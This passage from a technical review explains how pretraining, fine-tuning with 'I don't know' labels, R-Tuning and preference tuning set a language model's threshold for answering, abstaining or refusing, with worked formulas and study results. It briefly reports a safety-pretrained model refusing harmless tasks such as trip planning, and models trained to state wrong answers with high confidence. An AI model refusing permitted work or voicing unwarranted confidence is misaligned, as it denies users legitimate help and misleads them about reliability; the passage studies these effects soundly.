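*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) looked at whether such confidence is accurate at the level of meaning, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. Nearly all the base models tested were well calibrated when they answered directly, including some with a billion parameters or fewer. On mathematics problems, they became underconfident when they reasoned step by step before answering. Later training could also damage calibration. According to *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), earlier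 research consistently found that base models were better calibrated than models fine-tuned to follow instructions.

A developer who wants a model to abstain sensibly therefore doesn't have to create the confidence signal from scratch. But a base model with accurate confidence can still guess whenever people would usually have answered. In the birthday example, a model that knows nothing about a person spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, which accurately reflects its ignorance, but still names one of them 90% of the time.

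### Refusals before chat training

Log loss has no term for harm either. A base model refuses a request when a refusal is a likely continuation of the text so far. Researchers commonly assumed that refusal came entirely from later training, because ordinary web text was not written to teach chatbots to refuse.

A 2024 experiment showed that at least some models refuse harmful requests even without chat training. Researchers gave 100 harmful requests, written as dialogues between a user and an assistant, to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to the corresponding chat models. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models refused 90%.

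LLaMA 1's 48% refusal rate on harmful requests includes any response that opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". Its replies were short and blunt, and often said that it didn't understand or couldn't help. People commonly write things like "Sorry, I don't know how to do that" online, and such a reply involves no judgement about harm, so it is closer to an abstention than to a refusal. The 48% also doesn't show that harm prompted these replies, since LLaMA 1 might have responded the same way to harmless requests.

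A more serious objection is that these base models may have learned to refuse from other chatbots' output in their pretraining data, in which case their refusals come indirectly from chat training. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came out after ChatGPT, and by then people had posted many of its conversations online, including refusals. Developers also shape the corpus. For Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, they reported using earlier Qwen models to filter and write pretraining text and mixing in examples of instructions. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's corpus.

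LLaMA 1 and Pythia 12B partly answer this objection. The web text in LLaMA 1's corpus predates ChatGPT's release, and Pythia's corpus, the Pile, is older still. Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain dialogue between "User" and "Assistant". It refused all of them when the prompt began by describing the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite, though some of those replies were again claims of inability. Some refusal can therefore arise without ChatGPT text in the corpus. Contamination may still explain why the refusals of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 read so much like a chatbot's, while LLaMA 1's did not.

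Pythia's two results are also evidence against a fixed weight on harm in a base model. The added description changed the kind of conversation the model was continuing, and the refusal rate rose from 13% to 100%, even though the description contained no information about how harmful the requests were.

More recent base models refuse harmful requests at widely different rates. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports rates of 29.5% for a Ministral model, 47.5% for a LLaMA model and 97.5% for a Qwen model.

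Some developers now deliberately add refusals to the pretraining corpus. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a dataset called RefuseWeb, made from web pages whose text was classified as significantly harmful. A language model turned each page into a dialogue in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant declines and explains why. The speakers often have other names or roles, such as student and teacher, which adds variety.

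Here the training mix carries a cost weight, as one would expect from Elkan's analysis of rebalanced data. The training target is still log loss, but the people who choose the pages and write the instructions for the dialogues now decide which requests a refusal tends to follow. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that adding regular safety reflections during pretraining reduced the success rate of attacks on a base model from 9.89% to 2.92%, and to 1.01% in another version. It also describes over-refusals by a different safety-focused model, SafeLM, which declined to plan a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style and to design an advertisement for diapers. Two examples don't establish a rate, but they illustrate why low attack success alone doesn't show whether a model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

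### Training on responses alone

If a base model can already distinguish requests that tend to attract refusals, later training might only need to make refusals more likely. An, Kim and Kim (2024) tested something close to this in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*. Their method, Response Tuning, trains a model on an assistant's responses but leaves out the requests that ordinary fine-tuning includes.

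They applied the method to four base models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. For the safety experiment, they used sets of 1,000 responses that included 100, 200 or 500 refusals. They then tested the models on unsafe requests and on harmless requests with similar words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

Models trained with refusals in the mix declined far more unsafe requests than models trained without them. Their refusal rates approached those of models that had also seen the requests in training, although they needed more refusals to reach those rates. An and colleagues found no substantial difference in over-refusal between the two methods. A model that had learned only to refuse more often would also have refused harmless requests, so these models must have distinguished unsafe requests from harmless ones using something they already had.

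However, pretraining may not explain all of this. The refusals in the training data explained which safety policy the request would have broken. For example, a response saying that the assistant can't help with building weapons reveals a lot about the missing request. The models still had to connect these policies with requests they had never seen, but they didn't have to work out what counted as unsafe.

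An and colleagues got similar results without any further training. They started the prompt with a few sample responses, including one refusal, but left out the requests that had led to them. Two base models then handled both ordinary and unsafe requests about as well as when the prompt included the sample requests. A few sentences in the prompt can therefore supply much of the readiness to decline that a base model lacks.

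### Where a base model's threshold comes from

Pretraining gives a model a fairly good confidence signal, a stock of phrases for declining, and some ability to tell which requests those phrases tend to follow. It doesn't determine how unsure the model must be, or how likely harm must be, before it declines. That depends on the corpus, the prompt, and how a program turns the model's probabilities into a reply.

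The birthday example shows how much the method of picking a reply can matter. Kalai and colleagues count errors for a model that samples replies in proportion to their probabilities, and such a model abstains 10% of the time whatever its confidence. Suppose the program instead picks the most probable reply. If the model's confidence in its best date is c, that date has a probability of 0.9c, and "I don't know" has a probability of 0.1. The program therefore gives the date when c is above 1/9, an implicit threshold of about 11%, even though the model's training hasn't changed.

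| Share of writers who abstain | Implicit threshold | Implicit cost weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 1/8 |
| 25% | 33% | 1/2 |
| 40% | 67% | 2 |

With this way of choosing replies, adding abstentions to the corpus would help after all. Raising their share from 10% to 40% multiplies the implicit cost weight by 16, though nobody has decided that errors are 16 times as bad.

In practice, programs build a reply one token at a time, and this can undo the benefit. Suppose every reply that gives a date begins "She was born on", and these replies have a combined probability of 90%, while "I don't know" has 10%. A program that always takes the most probable next token will start with "She was born on", even if the model gives each possible date a low probability. Almost nothing but a date can follow those words.

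## What fine-tuning on examples teaches a model about declining

Fine-tuning on examples uses the same log loss as pretraining, so it also trains a model to match its training text. But a developer can test the model before writing the examples, and use "I don't know" as the answer to the questions it gets wrong.

Suppose a developer samples many answers to each of 1,000 questions. The base model is right 90% of the time on 300 of them, 60% of the time on another 300, and 30% of the time on the remaining 400. The developer labels a question "I don't know" if the model is right less than half the time, and with the correct answer otherwise. If the fine-tuned model can tell the three groups apart, it will answer new questions like the first 600 and abstain on new questions like the last 400.

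The table shows the expected results on 1,000 new questions with the same mix. In the last row, the developer attaches the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, so the model learns to abstain 40% of the time, whatever the question.

| Training labels | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 570 | 430 | 0 |
| "I don't know" on the 400 hardest questions | 450 | 150 | 400 |
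| "I don't know" on 400 random questions | 342 | 258 | 400 |

The share of declining examples determines how often the model abstains, and their placement determines whether it abstains on the right questions.

A developer who trains a model to abstain on questions it would answer correctly less than 50% of the time sets an implicit cost ratio of 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1. At this ratio, a wrong answer is as much worse than abstaining as abstaining is worse than a correct answer. This holds even if the developer never mentioned costs and chose 50% because it seemed a natural definition of not knowing. A training set with a correct answer for every question has a cut-off of 0, which teaches the model to answer everything.

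In practice, developers have to estimate the model's accuracy from a limited number of answers, which makes the cut-off less sharp. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, sampled 12 answers to each trivia question and used the label "I don't know" if more than 6 were wrong. If a model is right 40% of the time on a question, it will still get at least 6 out of 12 right about a third of the time, and the label will then be the answer. The two labels are equally likely at an accuracy of about 46%, which implies a cost ratio of about 0.85. A model that imitated these labels perfectly would therefore shift gradually from abstaining to answering as its accuracy rises.

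### R-Tuning

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, developed a method that teaches a model to state its confidence after each answer. It works as follows:

1. The base model answers every training question once.
2. A program compares each answer with the reference answer. Questions that the model got right go into a "certain" set, and the others go into an "uncertain" set.
3. The program builds a training example from each question and its correct answer. It adds a follow-up question about whether the answer is accurate, then "I am sure" for the certain set or "I am unsure" for the uncertain set.
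4. The developer fine-tunes the model with log loss on the answers and the statements of confidence.
5. In use, the model answers a question, receives the same follow-up, and completes "I am" with "sure" or "unsure".

R-Tuning implies a cut-off without setting one explicitly. Suppose the model can't distinguish between the questions in a group and gets 70% of them right. Then 70% of them are labelled "sure", and log loss is lowest when the model gives "sure" a probability of 70%. If a program picks the more probable word, it will output "sure" for any such group where the model is right more than half the time, which again gives a cost ratio of 1. A developer who accepted an answer only when "sure" had a probability above 90% would get a ratio of 9 from the same model.

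One variant sorts the questions without reference answers. The model answers each question ten times, and the half of the questions with the most disagreement among answers get the label "unsure". This fixes the share of declining examples at half, so the implied cost ratio depends on how hard the questions are. The ratio is 19 if the model is right 95% of the time at the cutoff in an easy set, and 1/4 if it is right 20% of the time at the cutoff in a hard set.

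Zhang, Diao and colleagues compared R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning on three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They used average precision, which is high when a model's correct answers rank above its wrong ones in confidence. On exam questions in subjects covered by the training data, LLaMA-13B scored 68.9 with R-Tuning and 51.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. But on factual questions from new domains, LLaMA-7B scored lower with R-Tuning (74.6) than without it (78.1). Average precision measures only the ranking by confidence, so these results don't show how confident a model should be before it answers.

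R-Tuning made models much more willing to decline. On three sets of unanswerable questions, such as ones with invented concepts or false premises, the R-Tuned models declined 87 to 99% of the time. Models with ordinary fine-tuning declined 1 to 35% of the time, even though the prompt allowed them to decline. Because no model should answer these questions, the results don't measure how often a model abstains needlessly.

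### What unfamiliar examples teach

The random labels in the first table correspond to an experiment by Kang and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on trivia questions in three ways. When every label was a correct answer, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When unfamiliar training questions were labeled "I don't know", the model abstained more as the test questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" labels were assigned at random, how often the model abstained no longer depended on familiarity.

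Their explanation is that a model struggles to learn the answers to unfamiliar training questions because pretraining has given it few useful associations between those questions and their answers. It can still lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions are like on average, and it then gives that kind of response to any unfamiliar question.

A multiple-choice experiment tested this explanation. The correct answers to familiar training questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. After fine-tuning, the model favoured the correct letter on new questions that were familiar. As questions became less familiar, its predictions approached an even split between B and C. Choosing B or C has nothing to do with caution, so abstention seems to be one of many responses that a model can be trained to give to unfamiliar questions.

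However, Kang and colleagues point out that their explanation covers questions that are entirely unfamiliar to the model, while many real questions are partly familiar. The threshold for answering usually falls in this middle range. Their results show how to make a model abstain when it knows nothing, but they show less about how it decides whether to answer when it has a 40% chance of being right.

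Keeping the original answers to unfamiliar questions in the training data can also do harm. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) had Google's PaLM 2-S answer each question 170 times, with varying sample questions in the prompt, and classed a question as unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown questions, all with correct answers.

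The model learned the unknown answers much more slowly than the known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training early, the unknown examples did almost no harm. When they continued until the model had memorized everything, it got more test questions wrong, including ones it could answer before fine-tuning. They estimated that memorizing a training set of only unknown examples would lower accuracy by 8.3 percentage points. For a set in which half the examples were unknown, that implies a drop of about 4 points, close to the observed drop from 43.0% to 38.8%.

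Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" prevented this drop. With early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of every 100 questions, it gave up about 7 correct answers and avoided about 35 errors, which is worthwhile if the error penalty is above about 0.2.

The labelling rule implied a far smaller penalty. It kept a question's answer as the label if the model was right even once in 170 attempts, which puts the threshold below 1% and the cost ratio below 1/100. Yet the model abstained on 41% of the test questions, while 36% of the questions in the source dataset counted as unknown. This is possibly because half the training labels were "I don't know", a mix that Elkan's work on rebalanced data suggests would push a model towards abstaining. The model may also have been unable to distinguish questions it never got right from those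 it rarely got right.

Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning on new facts causes errors. Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns to give answers that its existing knowledge doesn't support. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes another possibility, based on work by Sun and colleagues. After a model learns a new fact, the words in that fact's answer become more probable even in irrelevant contexts, so they may appear in answers to other questions.

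Gekhman and colleagues found some evidence that the model learns a habit. Training on unknown facts of some kinds, such as where places are, also increased errors on other kinds of question, such as who founded a company. But the estimated loss in accuracy was smaller on these other questions, at 3.0 points compared with 8.3 on the kinds used in training, so both explanations remain possible. The 2025 paper also criticizes earlier experiments for mixing different types of knowledge in training, and its own experiments separate them.

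This lesson has already influenced how developers train chat models. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta chose fine-tuning examples for Llama 3 that matched what the model had learned in pretraining.

### Recognition inherited from the base model

Labels can teach a model when to abstain only if something inside it differs between the questions it can answer and the ones it can't. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for such a difference in Google's Gemma 2 2B in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

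They tested the base model on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature was active almost only on known names such as LeBron James, and another almost only on unknown names such as Wilson Brown, an invented player. Both features behaved this way in all four categories.

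Ferrando and colleagues then altered these features in the chat model and asked it about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model abstain almost every time. When they changed the model's weights so that it could no longer produce this feature, abstentions fell sharply. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced abstentions slightly, and in one example it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown.

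The autoencoders had been trained only on the base model, so Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training reused an existing mechanism. A plausible cause is fine-tuning data that, according to Google's report on Gemma 2, encouraged the model to decline so that it would make up fewer facts.

These interventions were very strong, about twice the size of the model's normal internal activity, and had weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Strengthening the unknown-name feature also reduced attention to the name in the parts of the network that retrieve facts. The model may therefore have abstained partly because it could no longer recall the answer, so the experiment doesn't separate the threshold for answering from the knowledge it applies to.

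A model can also have a signal that its answer may be wrong and still answer. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that was active on text about unknown or undisclosed information. They tested it only on questions that the model answered rather than declined. Given one right and one wrong answer, the feature identified the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

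### Declining by default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that represent being unable to answer are active by default, and features that represent a familiar name suppress them. The model therefore answers when a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, the model made up a sport for Batkin.

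The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the model lacks the relevant fact. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose name may be familiar enough to suppress the default of declining even if the model can't answer the question. The resulting error would come from a confidence signal raised by familiarity alone, not from a low weight on mistakes.

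Lindsey and colleagues traced these connections in a simplified replacement for the model, then tested them by altering the original model. They say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes that may not be typical. Their experiments show that the mechanism operates on particular prompts in one model, but not how much of Claude's abstention it explains.

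It is unclear whether the default exists before chat training. A forum post, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, reports no sign of it in the base version of Gemma 2 2B. The model's most likely continuation of "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" was golf. Adding features from a prompt about Michael Jordan at twice their normal strength raised the probability of basketball from 3.4% to 12.5% and made it the top choice.

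This fits the idea that pretraining supplies recognition and chat training adds the default, but the evidence is weak because almost nobody would continue that sentence with "I don't know". Base models sometimes decline when a prompt looks like a conversation. In the post, removing the features specific to Jordan also did about as much damage as removing the same number of random features, so recognition may be spread widely across the network.

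### Joining a signal to a threshold

These experiments suggest that a model can get a signal from pretraining and learn from examples how to use it. The labels would then influence how weak the signal must be before the model declines. If so, a developer should be able to improve the signal and adjust the threshold separately.

Terven and colleagues had Qwen3-14B answer each question, and a separate step estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The system showed the answer only if this probability was above a threshold, which was 0.65 in one test and 0.85 in another. At first, they got the estimate by asking the original model whether its answer was true. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong, and used the copy's estimates instead.

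With the same two thresholds, average coverage on trivia questions rose from 20.2% to 30.9%, and the share of answers that were wrong fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. Fine-tuning had improved the signal without any change to the stated costs. But on NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, the new system scored worse than one that always abstained. A threshold of 0.85 corresponds to a cost ratio of about 5.7 only if the probabilities are accurate, and their accuracy evidently didn't transfer well enough to NQ-Open.

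Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, argue for keeping the threshold for answering outside the model, so that a developer can adjust it at any time. A model that has learned to reply with either an answer or "I don't know" has a fixed coverage. They trained models only to answer accurately, then used a separate estimator to decide which answers to show. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, the error rate among the answers shown averaged 8.1 percentage points lower than with R-Tuning at the same coverage.

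Most of the benefit came from training the models to answer more accurately, so that gap doesn't show that external thresholds are better in themselves. This training often weakened the models' own confidence signals, but an estimator fitted to the newly trained model's internal activity could still separate right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. Later training can therefore make an inherited signal harder to read without destroying the information behind it.

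Zhang, Wang and colleagues also note that "I don't know" labels apply to the version of the model that the developer tested. Suppose the labels use a 50% cut-off, and later training raises the model's accuracy on borderline questions from 50% to 70%. If the labels stay the same and the model continues to abstain on those questions, its implicit cost ratio rises from 1 to about 2.3.

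## How preference ratings shift the threshold

In preference tuning, a rater (a person or another model) picks the better of two responses without having to specify how bad an error is or how much an honest "I don't know" is worth. Training still converts these choices into numbers that set a threshold for answering.

### From choices to scores

The common method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a reward model on these choices and then makes high-scoring responses more likely. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the usual loss for training the reward model. When a rater prefers response A to response B, the loss is

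**−ln σ(R(A) − R(B))**

Here R is the score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the two responses have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. It drops to 0.13 if A scores 2 points more than B, and rises to 2.13 if A scores 2 points less.

Raters often disagree. The average loss is then lowest when σ(gap) equals the share of raters who chose A, so the gap in scores becomes the logarithm of the odds:

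**R(A) − R(B) = ln(share choosing A / share choosing B)**

A response ends up 1 point ahead if it wins 73% of the time, 2 points ahead if it wins 88%, and 3 points ahead if it wins 95%.

Preference ratings set the value of abstaining relative to answering. Suppose 88% of raters prefer a correct answer to "I don't know", and 73% prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer. On a log-odds scale with abstaining at 0, a correct answer earns about 2 points and a wrong one loses about 1. The correctness threshold is then 1/(2 + 1), or about 33%, so a model that maximizes expected reward should answer whenever its chance of being right is higher than that.

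The scores depend on how consistently raters choose one response over another, not on how much an error matters. If 95% of raters prefer "I don't know" to a wrong date for a film, and 95% also prefer it to a wrong dose of a medicine, both errors score 3 points lower than "I don't know". A rater who thinks the wrong dose is a thousand times worse than the wrong date can't record that, because raters only pick the response they prefer.

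Written guidance for a model's behaviour can also leave out how much worse one response is than another. OpenAI's Model Spec lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the damage from mistakes such as an incorrect medication dosage. Kalai and colleagues point to a ranking in the Spec that places an admission of uncertainty below a correct answer and above a wrong one, but the ranking doesn't give the size of either difference. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", and their summary of the changes mentions no numerical costs either.

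Even if raters followed this ranking perfectly, their comparisons wouldn't show how far apart the ranks are. Every comparison would favor the higher-ranked response, so the loss would keep falling as the gaps between scores grew. The size of each gap would depend on when the developer stopped training and how many comparisons of each kind the data contained. The gap between an abstention and a wrong answer might stay small only because few pairs compared the two.

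### Errors that raters miss

Contrary to the assumption so far, raters can miss wrong answers, because checking a claim takes time and a fluent wrong answer looks much like a right one.

Payoffs of 1 for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining give a threshold of 0.75. If raters catch only half of the wrong answers and treat the rest as correct, a wrong answer loses 3 points half the time and earns 1 point half the time, for an average loss of 1 point. The model then has the same incentives as if V and L were both 1, and the threshold falls to 0.5.

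In general, if raters catch a share d of the errors, the effective penalty is dL − (1 − d)V. When abstaining is free, this leads to a compact rule for the new threshold t′:

**1 − t′ = (1 − t)/d**

| Share of errors caught | Effective penalty | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 2 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, guessing never lowers the average rating, even though every rater believes that an error is three times as bad as a right answer is good. Telling these raters to be stricter would help less than giving them time to check. If they doubled the penalty to 6 but still caught only a quarter of the errors, the effective penalty would be only 0.75, and the threshold 0.43.

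The table assumes that raters miss every kind of error equally often, which is unlikely. Most raters would notice a wrong capital of France, but few would notice a wrong birthday for an obscure botanist. Models also tend to be least sure about obscure facts, so the discount is probably largest where abstaining would help most, and a single average for d would hide this.

The calculation also averages scores, whereas reward models are trained on raters' choices. If the reward model can't distinguish the errors raters would catch from those they would miss, it must give all wrong answers the same score. With the payoffs above, raters would prefer a wrong answer to "I don't know" about 5% of the time when they caught the error and 73% of the time when they missed it. The average, 39%, corresponds to a loss of only 0.45 points, which lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.31.

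### Habits that outlast the reward

Training usually includes a penalty for departing from the earlier model's probabilities, because a reward model is reliable only on responses similar to those in its training data. A model trained to maximize the reward alone can end up producing odd text that scores well. The penalty keeps the writing fluent, but it also preserves the earlier model's tendencies about when to abstain.

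The derivation below is an illustration and doesn't describe any developer's training run. It simplifies by treating answering as a single action with one expected reward, though a real model chooses among many possible answers. Let b be the strength of the penalty, and let k be the earlier model's log-odds of abstaining, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability of abstaining to its probability of answering.

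1. Answering earns p(V + L) − L on average, where p is the probability of being correct, and abstaining earns −C.
2. With the standard penalty, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best policy multiplies each action's earlier probability by exp(reward/b) and rescales the results to add up to 1.
3. The new log-odds of abstaining are therefore k plus the difference between the two rewards divided by b, or k + (L − C − p(V + L))/b.
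4. The model abstains half the time when the log-odds are 0. Solving for p gives the implicit threshold:

**p = (L − C + bk)/(V + L)**

Without the last term in the numerator, this is the correctness threshold. The term bk is the earlier model's habit multiplied by the strength of the penalty for departing from it.

If V = L = 1 and C = 0, the reward alone would put the threshold at 0.5. If the earlier model abstained 5% of the time, k = ln(0.05/0.95), or about −2.94. The implicit threshold is then about 0.35 when b = 0.1 and about −0.24 when b = 0.5. Since no probability is below zero, the model with b = 0.5 is more likely to answer than abstain at every level of confidence.

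| Penalty strength (b) | Implicit threshold | Abstains at p = 0 | Abstains at p = 0.25 | Abstains at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.49 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 99.9% | 89% | 5% |
| 0.5 | none | 28% | 13% | 5% |

The last column is the same in every row because the two actions have equal rewards at p = 0.5, so the model keeps its old rate. The bottom row is more worrying because a model that is certain to be wrong still answers 72% of the time, even though the reward model gives errors a full penalty.

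An observer who measured the threshold of 0.35 would infer a cost weight of about 0.54, although the reward's own weight is 1. The difference comes entirely from the earlier model, which might have abstained rarely because people seldom write "I don't know" on web pages. Pretraining can therefore still affect the threshold after two more stages of training. Conversely, if the fine-tuning examples had produced a model that abstained 95% of the time, the implicit threshold at b = 0.1 would be about 0.65.

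The penalty also makes the switch from abstaining to answering more gradual. Rearranging step 3 gives a policy temperature of b/(V + L), which rises from 0.05 when b = 0.1 to 0.25 when b = 0.5. Developers who strengthen the penalty to protect the model's writing therefore move the threshold and also make the switch less sharp.

How often a real model abstains may already depend on its confidence, for instance after training on "I don't know" labels. Suppose the earlier model had threshold t₀ and policy temperature T₀. Under the formula, the new threshold is then a weighted average of the reward's threshold and t₀, with weights V + L and b/T₀. If t₀ = 0.1, T₀ = 0.1 and b = 0.2, both weights are 2, and the new threshold is 0.3, halfway between 0.1 and the reward's 0.5.

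Treating answering as a single action probably understates how much training favours it over abstaining. Training can also make a model more likely to give the particular answers that raters like, which raises the expected reward for answering. There is little room to improve "I don't know" in the same way.

### How raters and reward models treat uncertainty

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues gave early evidence that preference data discourages uncertainty. They tested GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models from 2023, and traced overconfident wording through the stages of training. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the base model and the fine-tuned version used more hedges, such as "I think", than expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure". The version trained with RLHF used more expressions of certainty than hedges.

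They then examined how an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored plain, emphatic and hedged answers to questions about capital cities. Hedged answers scored lowest, averaging −1.86, compared with 0.82 for emphatic answers and 4.03 for plain ones.

The raters showed a much milder bias against hedging than the reward model did. In the preference datasets behind that model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, and in direct comparisons raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. If that means a split of about 45 to 55, the loss described earlier would produce a gap of 0.2 points, but the reward model's gap was nearly 6. The comparison is rough because the raters were judging very different texts, including summaries and conversations. Still, a reward model can apparently turn a slight tendency in the data into a large penalty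 for sounding unsure.

It is also unclear whether the raters' tendency to reject hedged texts is a bias. People and models hedge more when they are less likely to be right, so the hedged texts may have been worse. In Zhou and colleagues' own tests, language models were right 53% of the time when they expressed certainty and 32% of the time when they hedged. If the hedged texts were worse, a rater who always picked the better answer would reject them more often, even without disliking hedges.

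Leng and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the response fixed. They took responses from a standard test of reward models and made two copies of each, one ending with a random confidence score between 7 and 10 and the other with a score between 0 and 3. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with high confidence, whether raters had originally chosen or rejected the response. Differences in quality therefore can't explain the higher reward.

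Suppose such a preference gives every confident answer a bonus B, right or wrong. A correct answer then earns V + B and a wrong one loses L − B, so the threshold becomes (L − C − B)/(V + L), as if the penalty for abstaining had risen by B. With V = 1, L = 3 and C = 0, a bonus of 1 point lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.5, and a bonus of 3 points lowers it to 0. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, remark that RLHF can treat abstaining as unhelpful, which amounts to a high C and also lowers the threshold.

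Leng and colleagues' experiment didn't test this step, because it compared copies of the same answer with different confidence scores, and none of the copies abstained. A reward model could favor high confidence scores and still give "I don't know" a fair score. But Zhou and colleagues' tests with people suggest that a hedge has some of the same effect as an abstention. In a trivia game, participants saw only the opening words of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. About 90% relied on it when it began with a plain or emphatic phrase, and about 90% chose to look up the answer when it began with a hedge. A reward model that discourages hedging therefore removes a signal that makes people check.

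Leng and colleagues also showed that changing the reward changes the model. One of their two methods scores the response without its confidence statement, then adjusts the score:

**reward = score + 2 × (score − recent average) × (stated confidence − 0.5)**

A response that scores 1 point above the recent average gains 0.8 points if its stated confidence is 90% and loses 0.8 if it is 10%. For a response 1 point below the average, the signs reverse, so high confidence raises the score only when the response is above average. The other method retrains the reward model to give higher scores to high confidence on responses that raters chose and to low confidence on ones they rejected.

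The tests of both methods used two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Ordinary preference tuning generally made the models more accurate but widened the gap between their stated confidence and their actual accuracy. Both new methods reduced that gap without lowering accuracy overall. On a set of school mathematics problems, for example, retraining the reward model gave Llama 3 8B a calibration error 6.4 percentage points lower and an accuracy 2.7 points higher than ordinary preference tuning did.

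Changing the reward reduced the overconfidence, which is good evidence that the reward was one of its causes. But the methods count a response as good if it scores above average or if raters chose it, without using labels of which answers are true. So when raters miss an error, the corrected reward still encourages the model to state it confidently.

### Sharper probabilities

More recent work finds a similar pattern in the probabilities that models assign to their answers. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models from five families on questions about obscure facts. Wrong answers given a probability of at least 95% were 10 to 35 times as common in the instruction-tuned models. The extra confidence appeared only in the last layers of the network. In the early and middle layers, the wrong answer was barely ahead of the alternatives.

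Instruction-tuned models have gone through both fine-tuning and preference tuning, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ratings. The size of the increase may also be misleading. Suppose later training squares the odds a model gives each of its answers. An answer at 60% moves to 69%, one at 80% to 94%, and one at 82% to just over 95%. Every error that was between 82% and 95% now counts as a high-confidence error, but the model still ranks its answers in the same order, so its confidence is just as informative about which ones are likely to be wrong.

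In *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) examined whether real training preserves the order, using Llama 2 models. The versions trained with RLHF were more confident and gave less varied answers than the base versions. To measure uncertainty, the researchers sampled several answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and calculated how widely the answers were spread across the groups. On trivia questions, this measure separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better after RLHF than before, scoring 0.85 compared with 0.78 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Discarding the most uncertain quarter of the RLHF model's answers raised its accuracy from 84.4% to 92.6%.

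The wording of the answers was far less informative. On the same trivia questions, a count of hedging words separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.51, which is practically chance. So the signal needed for sensible abstention was still present after preference tuning, but almost none of it was visible in the answers.

Sharpening can also mislead anyone estimating cost weights. Suppose a model answers questions on which its confidence is 80% and abstains on those at 60%. Its cost weight, the odds at its threshold, lies between 1.5 and 4. If training squares the odds but the model still answers the same questions, those confidence levels become 94% and 69%, and the weight appears to lie between 2.25 and 16. An observer would wrongly conclude that the model had become more cautious.

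### Four recipes before and after preference tuning

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, measured both confidence and decisions at each stage of training. The study used four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters whose developers have published the intermediate versions: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Moon measured confidence on 500 multiple-choice questions and defined overconfidence as the average probability a model gave its chosen option minus the share of questions it answered correctly.

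Overconfidence rose in all four models between fine-tuning and preference tuning, by 0.093 on average, while accuracy barely changed. Most of the increase came from sharper probabilities. Moon calculated how much he had to flatten each model's probabilities to match its accuracy, and every model needed more flattening after preference tuning. With this correction, the versions before and after preference tuning were about equally well calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well.

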